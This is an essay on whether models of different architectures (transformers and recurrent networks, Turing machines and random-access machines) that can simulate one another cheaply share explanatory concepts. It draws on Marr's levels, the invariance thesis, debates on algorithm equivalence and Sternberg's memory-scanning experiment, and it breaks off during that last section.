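# When computational models with different architectures warrant the same explanatory vocabulary

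## What it means to simulate a model, and what it means to explain one

One computing system simulates another when it reproduces the other's behaviour, usually using more time or memory. Computer scientists have studied such simulations since the 1930s, and for many pairs of systems they can prove how much more is needed. Explaining a system, by contrast, means saying what it does and why, in terms such as "search", "lookup", "state" or "rule". Anyone who has explained one system in these terms soon has to decide whether they also fit a system with a different design. Knowledge about simulation might help with that decision. If two systems can simulate each other with little extra time or memory, do the same concepts explain both?

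Suppose, for example, that a text mentions "the harbour master at Lowestoft", discusses herring for three pages, and then repeats "the harbour master at". Two language models that predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) both continue with "Lowestoft". One is a transformer, the design behind most large language models. It keeps a record of every earlier token, and an operation called attention compares the current position with those records and passes forward information from the best matches. The other is a recurrent network, which takes in tokens one at a time and merges each into an internal state. When the phrase recurs, that state is the only trace of its first appearance. State-space models, a modern family of recurrent networks, compress everything earlier into a state of fixed size, however long the text is.

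Most people would say that the transformer looks up the earlier occurrence. It is less clear whether the recurrent network does. Something in its state must connect the phrase with the town, but it has no list of earlier tokens to consult. The answer depends largely on what "look up" means. If it means returning whatever followed the phrase last time, both models do it. If it means comparing the current phrase with stored records and reading out the match, correct completions alone are not enough evidence, and researchers have to examine the network's internals. They look for the circuit, the part of a trained network's computation that produces its behaviour on a given task, and test their account of it by intervention, changing an internal value while the network runs to see what depends on it.

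### Simulation and its price

An architecture is the fixed set of operations, memory and connections that a system has before it is given a program or trained weights. The program then determines what the system does. In a neural network, the weights do this instead; they are the strengths of the connections, which training adjusts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a trained network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the virtual machine (software that imitates a computer) that runs the program. He compares the network's activations, the values passed between its layers during a run, to the program's memory. The note is informal, but Olah thinks the analogy goes deep. He argues that a line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reverse engineer who doesn't know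 what x and y stand for, so anyone who wants to understand a network must somehow divide its activations into parts with separate meanings.

The word "model" can refer to either a machine or a program running on it. Most theorems about simulation concern virtual machines and give the computing resources one machine needs to run any program written for another, whereas explanations mostly concern a single program. For example, a laptop can sort a thousand names by bubble sort, which keeps swapping neighbours that are out of order and may need half a million comparisons. It can also use quicksort, which splits the list around a chosen name, treats each part the same way, and needs about eleven thousand comparisons on average. The explanations differ even though the machine is the same and there is nothing to simulate. With neural networks, it is harder to move a program from one machine to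 another. A programmer can recompile a program for a new computer, but engineers who want a recurrent network to do what a transformer does normally have to train it, and training is not guaranteed to produce the same program.

In the loosest sense, a system S simulates a system M if their outputs agree under some encoding. That is, d(S(e(x))) = M(x) for every input x, where e encodes M's inputs for S and d decodes S's outputs. A stricter sense also requires S to follow M's steps. A translation τ maps states of S to states of M, and whenever S is in a state that τ maps to m, and M would move from m to m′, S must reach a state that τ maps to m′ within k steps. Here k measures the overhead in time. S may also need extra memory, extra depth (layers that have to run one after another) or extra size (units and weights).

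Two machines can add the same numbers but need very different amounts of storage. A machine that adds ten-digit numbers by carrying needs to store only the sums of single digits, with and without a carry, which makes 200 entries. A machine that looks up the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers in a table needs 10²⁰ entries and never carries. Cognitive scientists would call the two machines weakly equivalent because they compute the same function, and would reserve strong equivalence for machines that also share an algorithm and its pattern of resource use.

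Any computation done by the translation must also be counted. A box that returns the two numbers it receives, unchanged, meets the loose definition of simulating an adder if the decoding rule may add them, even though the decoder does all the adding. Causal abstraction is a stricter relation that also requires interventions on the system to match interventions on the algorithm under the translation.

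### Marr's three levels

The best-known scheme for distinguishing kinds of explanation comes from vision research. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book on vision, Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires understanding it at three levels, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns what the device computes and why. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. Marr took these conditions to define addition, although a register that rolled over to zero at a hundred pounds would also satisfy them. They still show that the reason for adding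 comes from the shop rather than the machine. The algorithmic level covers how the numbers are represented and the procedure that works on them, for instance decimal digits added from the right, with a carry whenever a sum exceeds nine. The implementational level is the physical realisation. A child with a pencil may use the same algorithm as the transistors in the register. Marr's other example was a noughts-and-crosses machine. Two engineers built it from Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, and it ran a more or less standard algorithm for never losing.

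Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, so a finding at one often leaves the others open. He and Tomaso Poggio proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception convinced them that the brain does not use the first and probably uses something like the second, but their computational theory stayed the same. The two algorithms could be distinguished by their failures, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways under difficult conditions.

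Marr's remarks on numerals bear on simulation. He defines a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with a specification of how it does so. The decimal numeral 37 makes explicit how the number breaks down into powers of ten, and the binary numeral 100101 makes explicit how the same number breaks down into powers of two. In decimal, it is easy to see that 1000 is a power of ten but hard to see that 1024 is a power of two. The reverse is true in binary, where 1024 is a one followed by ten zeros and 1000 is 1111101000. Roman numerals make arithmetic laborious, especially multiplication, and Marr considered this a key reason why Rome did poorly in mathematics.

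Translating between Roman, decimal and binary numerals takes little computation. XXXVII can be turned into 37 in one pass from left to right, and the schoolbook method of converting between decimal and binary takes a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number's length, which is very little by the standards of complexity theory. But it is a lot for someone who only wants to know whether a thousand-digit number is a power of ten, because reading the decimal digits takes a thousand steps and converting them from binary first takes more than a million. Marr's computer engineer has a similar problem. Electronic circuits suit binary and people want decimal, so the engineer can either convert at both ends or use less efficient decimal circuits. General-purpose computers of Marr's day converted, and pocket calculators used decimal circuits. Whether a translation counts as easy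 therefore depends on what the result is for, and two descriptions that are easy to translate between may still differ in what they make easy to see.

### Where the architecture belongs

Marr's middle level includes the algorithm but has no place for the abstract machine that runs it. According to Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, the cognitive scientists Allen Newell and John Anderson both suggested dividing this level into algorithms and the cognitive architecture that executes them. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Levelling the Field*, also treats architecture as a level separate from algorithm and implementation. According to Varma (2014), in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*, an architecture contains basic representations for encoding information, basic operators that transform them, and a control structure that schedules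 the operators. Two architectures can have similar operators but schedule them differently. For example, ACT-R and 4CAPS, two simulated architectures for modelling human thought, both use if-then rules called productions, but ACT-R fires one production at a time, while 4CAPS fires every production whose condition matches.

In machine learning, the level at which an architecture belongs depends on the system being analysed. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) analysed DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. They put its learning rule at the algorithmic level and its neural network, including the architecture, at the implementational level. When they analysed DQN's image-processing network by itself, they put its architecture at the algorithmic level and the computer chips at the implementational level. They expected readers to disagree with some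 of these assignments, and they too considered splitting the middle level. If architecture belongs with the algorithm, or just beneath it, the difference between a transformer and a recurrent network may be a reason to describe their algorithms in different words, but it is no reason to do so if architecture is mere implementation.

Some neuroscientists doubt that the levels can be separated in brains and neural networks. In *Marr’s three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, Pillow (2024) grants that they can be in digital computers, where a textbook can present the sorting problem, then the sorting algorithms, then the hardware. But he argues that in a neural network the wiring and the learning rule are often fundamental to what the network can compute. He quotes the vision scientist Tony Movshon, who says Marr's advice is anathema to anyone who believes that "the connection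 is the computation". Pillow also says that recurrent networks could be assigned to any of the three levels, depending on how one frames the problem, and that in his experience arguments about the right answer have not been productive. Ku and colleagues, who favour the levels, concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

The best reply is that very different materials can share a pattern of organisation that yields the same result, as Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*. In one of their examples, from gene regulation, two components inhibit each other. Over a broad range of parameter values, this arrangement acts as a switch that needs a strong input to turn on and turns off only when the input has dropped well below that level. A biologist can work this out from the diagram without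 knowing which molecules play the two parts. Someone who knew only the molecules would have to simulate each mechanism separately, and would miss what the mechanisms have in common. Bechtel and Shagrir still think implementation matters, because not every set of parts meets the conditions under which the pattern works.

Pillow's objection is a reason to doubt Marr's advice to begin from the top and treat the levels as independent. It is a weaker objection to the idea that two differently built systems can share an algorithm. In a trained network, the same weights encode both the wiring and the program, which makes the algorithm hard to find. But the example of the switch shows that several systems can share a real organisation even when nobody could have discovered it without studying the parts. For comparing neural networks, it seems sensible to keep Marr's levels and add the one that Newell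 and Anderson wanted.

### The levels in language models

Engineers specify a language model's training objective exactly, though they do not write its algorithm, and Ku and colleagues start from that objective. A model trained to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where frequency does not affect which answer is correct. McCoy and colleagues found this effect in GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Asked to count the letters in a list, GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. On a simple cipher, it scored 51 per cent when the decoded message was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable string of words. This explanation does not refer to attention. A recurrent network with the same training objective ought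 to show the same weakness, and the explanation would then cover both models, however much computation one needs to simulate the other.

At the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues borrow methods from experimental psychology, chiefly error analysis. Models that handle both images and text are highly accurate at finding an object with one conspicuous feature, but when only a combination of features marks the target, their accuracy falls as the number of other objects rises. The models also report illusory conjunctions, such as a red circle in a picture that contains a red square and a blue circle. People show similar patterns, and Ku and colleagues infer that both people and models process several items in parallel, with representations that reuse the same features across items. They are applying a vocabulary used for brains to artificial networks on the basis of behaviour alone. The inference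 is reasonable, but nothing rules out a different algorithm that produces the same errors.

For the implementational level, Ku and colleagues list techniques such as activation patching, in which a researcher replaces the activations at one place in a network and observes the effect on the output. Researchers using such techniques have identified induction heads, attention components that copy material from earlier in the text and so are a likely source of the transformer's "Lowestoft". Ku and colleagues class induction heads as implementational, but they could equally be classed as algorithmic, since "find the earlier occurrence and copy what came next" describes a procedure without mentioning the weights. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, give a clearer example of how claims about one ability divide among the levels. The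 claim that a model completes sentences grammatically is computational. The claim that it first finds the subject, then determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the verb form is algorithmic. The claim that a certain set of neurons encodes the subject's number is implementational.

A description can be right at one of these levels and wrong at the next. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that this is true of symbolic accounts of thought, which explain reasoning and language by rules that operate on symbols. These accounts traditionally rested on evidence that people combine familiar parts in new ways, produce an unlimited variety of sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do much of this. For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure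 found in no sentence of its training data. So this behaviour no longer shows that people, or networks, apply symbolic rules internally. But the networks acquired the behaviour by training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. On this view, the grammar correctly describes the problem that the network solves, and the network approximates the grammar very well but not perfectly. Saying that the network follows the grammar would then explain its behaviour well at the computational level, but might be false at the algorithmic level.

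Griffiths and colleagues leave open the possibility that a network implements a symbolic system. They note that the field still lacks a theory of when to conclude that one type of system implements another.

Saying that a model "approximates" a system also leaves open what the model is meant to capture. Danks (2013), in *Moving from Levels & Reduction to Dimensions & Constraints*, imagines a model of human arithmetic that predicts the answer 93 to 76 + 17, and a person who answers 83. The model's equations do not determine whether this answer counts against it or whether lapses of attention are outside its scope. Danks complains that Marr's levels bundle commitments that can vary separately: which parts of a model stand for something real inside the system, how close an approximation the model aims at, and whether it claims that the behaviour is optimal. The complaint is fair, and it also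 applies to single words. Someone who says that a network "looks up" a phrase may be claiming that it stores records and compares them, or only that it produces the right output.

### A proposition about cost

One proposal is that models should share descriptive concepts if they can simulate each other with little overhead, and that a large difference in the computational resources required justifies different concepts. This combines two existing ideas. The invariance thesis in complexity theory is that all reasonable general-purpose machines can simulate one another with modest overhead, so we can call a computation efficient without specifying the machine. Strong equivalence in cognitive science is a standard under which two systems share an algorithm only if, among other things, their patterns of resource use match. Neither idea alone is enough to determine which words to use.

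Marr came near the proposition when he answered the common objection that the brain works in parallel and a computer serially. He replied that the distinction belongs to the level of the algorithm and is "not fundamental at all", since anyone can rewrite a parallel program as a serial one, though not necessarily the reverse. He concluded that a computer could perform the same tasks, but he did not estimate how much longer the serial program would take. One processor can do the work of p processors by performing their steps in turn, but it needs about p times as long. If ten billion units work in parallel for a tenth of a second, a single processor of the same speed would need about thirty years to do the same work. Marr's conclusion about the tasks still holds, but someone who held the proposition would still distinguish "parallel" from "serial" because the difference in running time is so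 large.

The proposition is imprecise as it stands. "Cheaply" may refer to time, memory, depth or size, and a simulation that uses little of one may use a lot of another. The resources needed may also depend on which system is simulating the other. It also matters whether the proposition concerns architectures or trained networks. The example of the laptop with two sorting programs already refutes the crudest version, which says that if machines can simulate each other efficiently, all their programs share a common description. A more careful version would concern whether one trained model, with its particular weights, can follow the steps of another efficiently, counting the resources needed for translation.

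One rival view is that vocabulary should follow the function computed: if both models return whatever came after the earlier phrase, for any phrase, both look it up. This works well for "adds" but badly for "carries", since the machine with 10²⁰ stored sums adds without carrying. The other rival view is that vocabulary should follow the mechanism present, so the recurrent network looks the phrase up only if interventions reveal something that functions as stored records and something that selects among them. The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same mechanism. Varma observes that the productions of ACT-R and 4CAPS are nearly alike as mechanisms, but modellers understand them quite differently, in ACT-R as goal-driven routines for fetching information and in 4CAPS as constraints that strengthen or suppress one another. He places the 4CAPS productions closer to the weighted links of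 certain neural networks than to their counterparts in ACT-R. A defender of the mechanism view could answer that firing productions one at a time and firing them all together are different mechanisms, but then the mechanism includes more than the single production, and the defender has to say how much of the surrounding organisation to include.

The function view is strongest at Marr's computational level, where the amount of computation a simulation needs hardly matters. The remaining dispute is over the middle level, where terms like "search", "lookup" and "state" are usually applied. There the proposition and the mechanism view lead to different verdicts whenever two networks could imitate each other with little extra computation but run different procedures. They also lead to different verdicts whenever two networks work similarly inside, although imitation between their architectures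 takes a lot of computation in general.

The outcome matters in practice for mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer trained networks. He and colleagues list among the field's main assumptions that features (the meaningful units of a network's internal representation) and circuits are universal across models. Researchers disagree about whether their methods should therefore work on any architecture. Some see no need because, in their view, the hard part is understanding even one system that produces fluent language, and the next will be easier. Safety may in any case require only one interpretable model at each level of capability, provided that people can make the case for using that one. Others point out that today's language models may not be the design that leads to the most capable systems, in which case researchers would learn less than they hope from methods that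 depend on the details of today's models. On a middle view, working across architectures is weak evidence that a method has found the learned algorithm rather than some peculiarity of the machine, because different architectures trained on the same data seem to converge, to some extent, on similar algorithms.

If the proposition holds, these researchers could use a theorem about simulation to decide in advance which of their concepts apply to a new architecture. If the mechanism view is right, they have to examine the inside of each network to find out. A transformer's records grow with the text, whereas a recurrent network's fixed-size state eventually has to lose something. A researcher who carries the word "lookup" over from the transformer without checking may expect the recurrent network to find "Lowestoft" as readily after three hundred pages as after three.

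## Turing machines and random-access machines

If low-overhead simulation ever justifies a shared vocabulary, it should do so for the classical machines of computer science. Theorems give the overhead in both directions, and anyone can read the programs to see how they work.

### Three machines

The machine that Alan Turing described in 1936 has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that rests on one cell at a time. Given the symbol under the head and the machine's current internal state, a finite table of rules determines what the head writes, whether it moves one cell left or right, and which state comes next. The tape is as long as the computation needs, but the head cannot jump, so getting from cell 3 to cell 900 takes 897 steps. A multi-tape machine has several tapes, each with its own head, and a single table of rules that depends on the symbols under all the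 heads.

The random-access machine, or RAM, is closer to a real computer than a Turing machine is. *Time Bounded Random Access Machines* (Cook and Reckhow, 1973) introduced a version in which a fixed program works on an endless row of numbered registers, each able to hold a whole number of any size. The program can add, subtract, copy, read, print, and jump to another line if a register is positive. It can also copy from the register whose number is stored in another register. This indirect instruction lets a short program reach any register in one step, including one whose number it has just calculated. Because one register can hold an enormous number, Cook and Reckhow considered two measures of an instruction's running time, a constant one and a logarithmic one that grows with the length of the numbers involved.

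### How the machines simulate one another

A one-tape machine can simulate several tapes by storing them side by side. One compound symbol might stand for "a on the first tape, b on the second", with extra marks to show where each head would be. To simulate one step, the machine sweeps across the used part of its tape to collect the marked symbols and sweeps back to make the changes. In T steps the original heads can travel at most T cells from where they started, so each sweep takes time at most proportional to T, and the whole simulation at most proportional to T².

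For some tasks, this quadratic overhead is unavoidable. One example is checking whether a string of n letters is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. A two-tape machine copies the string to its second tape, returns one head to the start, and compares the letters as the heads move in opposite directions, which takes about 3n steps. A one-tape machine can carry each letter across the string to compare it with its partner, which takes steps proportional to n². Richard Lipton, in *old ideas and lower bounds on sat* (2010), credits F. C. Hennie with proving that a one-tape machine cannot improve on this quadratic growth.

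Hennie's method uses strings made of a word of n binary digits, then n zeros, then the word reversed. For any line between two neighbouring cells among the zeros, the crossing sequence is the list of the machine's internal states each time the head crosses that line. It carries all the information that passes between the two sides of the tape. If two different words gave the same crossing sequence at the same line, the machine would also accept a string that joined the left part of one palindrome to the right part of the other, because the run on each side would go exactly as before. But the joined string is not a palindrome, so the 2ⁿ words need 2ⁿ different crossing sequences at every line. Most of these must be long, because there are too few short ones. For a typical word, the head therefore crosses each of about n lines a number of times proportional to n.

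In *Combinatorial lower bound arguments for deterministic and nondeterministic Turing machines*, Wolfgang Maass proved an optimal quadratic lower bound for simulating two tapes with one. The bound holds even when the machine has an extra tape from which it reads the input once, from left to right, so the slowness isn't due to using the same tape for the input and the working. Such proofs are unusual, and Katz (2007), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, calls crossing-sequence arguments rare examples of a direct lower bound on the power of a whole class of machines. For most pairs of systems, then, a claim that simulation is slow means only that nobody has found a fast simulation.

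To simulate a RAM, Cook and Reckhow's multi-tape machine keeps a list on one tape of the address and contents of every register the RAM has written to, in order of address. Each RAM instruction takes a small fixed number of passes along this list. With the logarithmic charge, a RAM that runs for time T produces a list whose length is at most proportional to T, so the simulation takes about T². With the constant charge, the largest number can double at every step and reach a length proportional to T, so the list can be up to T² long and the simulation takes about T³. A RAM can simulate a multi-tape machine much faster. It stores each tape in two arrays, one for each half, and each simulated step takes only as long as handling an address, so the simulation takes about T log T with the logarithmic charge.

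These overheads compound. If a RAM runs for time T with the logarithmic charge, a Turing machine with several tapes can simulate it in at most about T² steps, so a machine with one tape can do it in at most about T⁴.

### The invariance thesis

Cees Slot and Peter van Emde Boas generalised from such results. Their invariance thesis, as stated in *Beta Reduction is Invariant, Indeed* (Accattoli and Dal Lago, 2014), is that reasonable models of computation simulate one another with polynomially bounded overhead in time and constant-factor overhead in space. If the original computation takes time T, the simulation's running time stays below some fixed power of T, such as T² or T⁴. The claim about space is harder to establish, because a tape that records addresses as well as contents uses memory that may not be counted for a RAM. In *The problem of space invariance for sequential machines*, Slot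 and van Emde Boas (1988) studied how to measure a RAM's memory and simulated it using perfect hashing, a compact way of storing scattered addresses. Many applications need only the claim about time, which Accattoli and Dal Lago call the weak invariance thesis.

The word "reasonable" excludes some models. If a RAM could multiply numbers of any length in one step, n successive squarings would turn 2 into a number with about 2ⁿ binary digits, too many for a Turing machine to write down in polynomial time. Accattoli and Dal Lago point out that the time counted for each operation on such a machine must depend on the length of the numbers involved. The thesis is partly a definition, since theorists can respond to a counterexample by calling the model unreasonable. But it is still informative, because many independently designed models satisfy it.

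Some models satisfy it only under a well-chosen translation. The lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that computes only by substituting expressions into one another, can produce an exponentially long result in a linear number of steps. Despite this similarity to the multiplication problem, Accattoli and Dal Lago proved that the number of steps is a reasonable measure of time under a standard order of evaluation. Their simulation stores each repeated part once, refers back to it, and outputs the result in this compressed form. The overhead is polynomial only if the result can stay compressed, because writing it out in full may still take exponential time.

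The thesis allows theorists to call a problem tractable without naming a machine. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and a polynomial running time with polynomial overhead is still polynomial. Accattoli and Dal Lago say that P and every larger time class of this kind are the same on all reasonable models, but that classes below polynomial time depend heavily on the model.

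### Applying complexity theory to minds and networks

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij uses this independence to reason about minds. In "The Tractable Cognition Thesis" (2008), van Rooij argues that a function can describe what a cognitive system computes only if the function is tractable. In *Cognition and Intractability*, van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues illustrate intractability with a customer who wants the best combination of pizza toppings. Thirty toppings allow more than a billion combinations. A brain that evaluated a hundred of them per second would need about four months to evaluate them all, and with forty toppings it would need three and a half centuries.

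The difficulty depends on what "best" means. If the value of a pizza is just the sum of the values of its toppings, the customer can go through the menu once and take everything they like. If toppings can also go well or badly together in pairs, the problem becomes NP-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Theorists defined NP-hardness using Turing machines, but van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) argue in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* that the result carries over to other formalisms, including recurrent neural networks and cellular automata (grids of simple units that respond to their neighbours). NP-hardness can therefore matter to psychologists even though brains are not Turing machines. If a network could solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, and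 a Turing machine could simulate the network with polynomial overhead, the Turing machine could also solve the problem in polynomial time. They conclude that an NP-hard function cannot explain, at Marr's computational level, something people do in seconds or minutes. *Why cognitive scientists should care about computational complexity* (van Rooij, 2018) lists fifteen purportedly intractable theories to which this conclusion might apply, covering abilities from drawing analogies to updating beliefs by Bayes' rule.

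Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who explain behaviour as a rational response to the environment, had argued that such results are harmless because people behave only *as if* they performed the rational calculation, much as birds fly without knowing aerodynamics. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues consider five meanings of "as if" and find that none removes the problem. If people use a quick heuristic whose answers differ from the theory's, the theory describes the wrong function. If they approximate the function, the approximation has to be tractable, and for Bayesian inference several kinds of approximation are also NP-hard. This objection seems right for a theory about which function people compute, but Chater and Oaksford could still use the calculation to explain why a roughly similar function is useful.

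The argument has two weaker points. First, NP-hardness concerns the hardest inputs, which people may rarely meet. Van Rooij's own remedy is to let running time grow exponentially in some quantity that stays small in everyday life, as long as it grows only polynomially in the size of the input. She therefore thinks that equating "tractable" with "polynomial" could exclude true theories. Second, her 2018 talk places quantum computers under the invariance thesis alongside Turing machines and neural networks. Nobody knows how to simulate a quantum computer on a classical one with polynomial overhead, and the belief that quantum computers cannot solve NP-hard problems efficiently is a separate conjecture. Her conclusion about human abilities could still hold if the thesis did not cover quantum computers.

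### Binary search on a tape

This reasoning leaves out how a mind or network computes its function. Words for procedures are harder to apply across different machines. Suppose a RAM holds a million items in sorted order and has to find one of them. Binary search checks the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, 20 probes are enough. A programmer asked why the machine is so fast would say that it uses binary search.

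On a tape, the same list takes up a million cells, counting the stretch that holds one item as one cell. Binary search moves the head 500,000 cells from the left end to the middle, then 250,000 to the next probe, then 125,000, and so on, for a total of about a million. A plain scan from left to right takes a million cells at worst and half a million on average. Binary search is therefore usually slower than the scan, even before including the counting needed to find each midpoint. Cook and Reckhow's general simulation would be even slower, because it makes at least one pass along the million-item list for each of the 20 probes.

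This does not contradict their theorem, although going from 20 probes to a million moves looks like much more than polynomial overhead. The theorem covers computations that take at least as long as reading the input, and reading a million items takes a million steps on either machine. A fairer comparison includes reading the list and then answering a million queries, one at a time. The RAM needs about 21 million steps (a million to read and 20 million probes). The tape machine needs about a trillion, which is less than the square of 21 million, as expected from the theorem.

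The tape machine still performs a binary search in the sense that it makes the same 20 comparisons in the same order. If each comparison took an hour of laboratory work, "binary search" would still explain why it finishes within a day. But when movement takes up most of the time, the phrase correctly describes the procedure without explaining its speed. If all the queries were available in advance, a programmer with several tapes would instead sort them by merging, which works well on tape, and then go through both lists together in a single pass. The tape machine could then do the whole job quickly, in something like a hundred million moves, and "sort and merge" would explain its speed.

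So the proposition that efficient simulation justifies shared concepts fails for "binary search" if "efficient" means polynomial, but it works better with a stricter standard. Cook and Reckhow also compared the RAM with a machine that stores its program in the same registers as its data and has no indirect instruction. To reach a calculated address, this machine writes the address into one of its own instructions and then executes it. It needs at most six instructions to replace one RAM instruction, and the two machines' running times differ by no more than a constant factor. "Binary search" explains the speed of both machines, even though they access memory by different mechanisms.

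### Parallel machines

Polynomial equivalence does not hold for machines that can use enormous numbers of processors. In 1976 Ashok Chandra and Larry Stockmeyer proposed the parallel computation thesis, that the time a parallel machine needs is polynomially related to the *space* a sequential machine needs. The usual parallel model is a set of random-access machines that share a memory, and their number may grow exponentially with the running time.

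Two simulations show why parallel time should correspond to sequential space. A sequential machine with s cells of memory has at most cˢ possible configurations, for some constant c, and a parallel machine can give each one its own processor. In the first round, every processor works out which configuration comes next. In the second, it reads the answer of the processor for that next configuration, which gives the configuration two steps ahead. Each further round doubles the distance, so a number of rounds proportional to s is enough to find the end of a computation that might take the sequential machine exponentially many steps. In the other direction, a sequential machine can find what any one processor held at a given moment by recalculating the values it depended on one at a time, reusing the same memory. This needs little space but may need exponential time.

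A parallel machine with a processor for every possible pizza could easily solve the problem that van Rooij calls intractable, finding the best pizza in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of toppings. Her inference about people still holds because brains have a limited number of parts. If ten billion units each evaluated a hundred pizzas per second, they would finish 30 toppings in about a millisecond, but 70 toppings would take them 37 years. "Tractable" therefore carries over from Turing machines to brains only with an assumption about hardware that is not part of the word's meaning.

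### Matching step for step

A polynomial bound does not restrict what the simulating machine does between one step of the original and the next. Yuri Gurevich's abstract state machines offer a finer criterion. The state of such a machine is a collection of objects with functions and relations defined on them, such as a list, two limits and a target. Its program consists of conditional updates such as "if the middle item is smaller than the target, move the lower limit to the middle". The programmer chooses the basic operations, so "read the middle item" can be part of a single step without assuming tapes or registers.

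Two algorithms are behaviourally equivalent if they have the same states, initial states and transitions. Gurevich proved that every algorithm that does a bounded amount of work per step and satisfies a few general postulates is behaviourally equivalent to some abstract state machine. By this criterion, binary search on a RAM and binary search on a Turing machine are different algorithms, because the Turing machine version goes through hundreds of thousands of states that the RAM version does not have.

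Whether two programs are behaviourally equivalent still depends on what counts as a step. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) describes a tree with 63 yes-or-no facts at its branching points and 64 possible outputs. One program checks six facts, each chosen according to the previous answer, and returns the output it arrives at. Another checks all 63 facts and has a separate rule for each of the 2⁶³ possible combinations. Most people would call the first a search and the second a table lookup, but if each program does all its work within one step, the two are behaviourally equivalent. To distinguish them, a programmer has to record in the state which facts the program has checked.

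### When are two algorithms the same?

Behavioural equivalence can also be too strict. Blass and colleagues compare two versions of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor. One repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder after division by the smaller. The other, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. For 1,000 and 3, the first version needs 2 divisions and the second needs 335 subtractions. For 1,000,000 and 3, the first still needs 2, but the second needs 333,335. The number of subtractions can grow exponentially with the number of digits, yet most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm. On a Turing machine that represents numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the two programs become identical.

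The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation that captures when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass and colleagues argue that none exists. Competent people disagree about cases such as Euclid's algorithm, and one person may answer differently for different purposes. For example, a program that feeds the output of one calculation into another can store the whole intermediate result, or it can save memory by recalculating each character when needed, which takes quadratic instead of linear time. Someone working under strict limits on time and memory will count these as two algorithms, but someone with a fast machine and plenty of memory may count them as one.

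A difficulty remains even when the person and the purpose are fixed. An equivalence relation must be transitive, so if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass and colleagues construct a chain of programs between the tree search and the table lookup. Each uses a table for the first k facts and searches the rest of the tree one fact at a time. Going from k to k + 1 looks like a minor bookkeeping change, but 62 such changes turn the search into the lookup. Anyone who counts each program and the next as the same algorithm, and wants an equivalence relation, must also count the search and the lookup as the same algorithm.

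One can give up on a single relation and still define relations for limited uses. Blass and colleagues discuss an earlier attempt of this kind, Noson Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, which covers only programs for a basic class of functions on whole numbers. Yanofsky called sameness subjective and noted that each choice of relation yields its own set of algorithms. At one extreme every program is a separate algorithm, and at the other all programs that compute the same function are one. Jan Bergstra and Kees Middelburg, in *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014), assume that a family of relations captures the intuitive notion to some degree, and they define one for programs that map a fixed number of bits to a fixed number of bits. *Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) proposes that two functional programs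 express the same algorithm if they have the same execution traces. On this definition, two differently written programs that return a truth value unchanged count as one algorithm.

Another example from Blass and colleagues shows how far a relation chosen for a purpose can help. A teacher sorts N exams by dividing them into stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the stacks. With one paper per stack this is mergesort, and with a single stack it is insertion sort. For a fixed N, a chain of small changes in stack size connects the two. But if the purpose is to predict how sorting time grows with class size, a relation based on growth rates is transitive and still separates them. Time grows like N log N for any fixed stack size and like N² for any fixed number of stacks, so no chain of fixed stack sizes reaches insertion sort. This relation compares families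 of computations, with one computation for each N, so it cannot classify how a teacher sorts exactly a hundred papers or what one trained network does with inputs of one fixed length.

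## Serial and parallel models of human memory search

A programmer can read a machine's rules and see whether it performs a binary search. Psychologists usually have to infer the steps of a mental process from people's answers and response times. In the 1960s a simple memory experiment seemed to show that response times were enough to identify those steps. The arguments that followed led cognitive scientists to work out what it means for two systems to share an algorithm.

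### Sternberg's experiment

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed students between one and six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. After a two-second pause and a warning signal, a test digit appeared. The student pulled one lever if the digit had been in the list and another if it had not, then tried to recall the list in order. The eight students whose data he reported pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so he could assume that the list was in memory and that the response time included the time taken to consult it.

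The average response time rose in an almost perfect straight line with the number of digits in the list. Each extra digit added about 38 milliseconds to a base of about 397, so an answer about four digits took roughly 549 milliseconds. In a second experiment, students used the same list of one, two or four digits for a long run of trials. The slope was again about 38 milliseconds per digit, even though the students had already used each list on an average of 120 trials.

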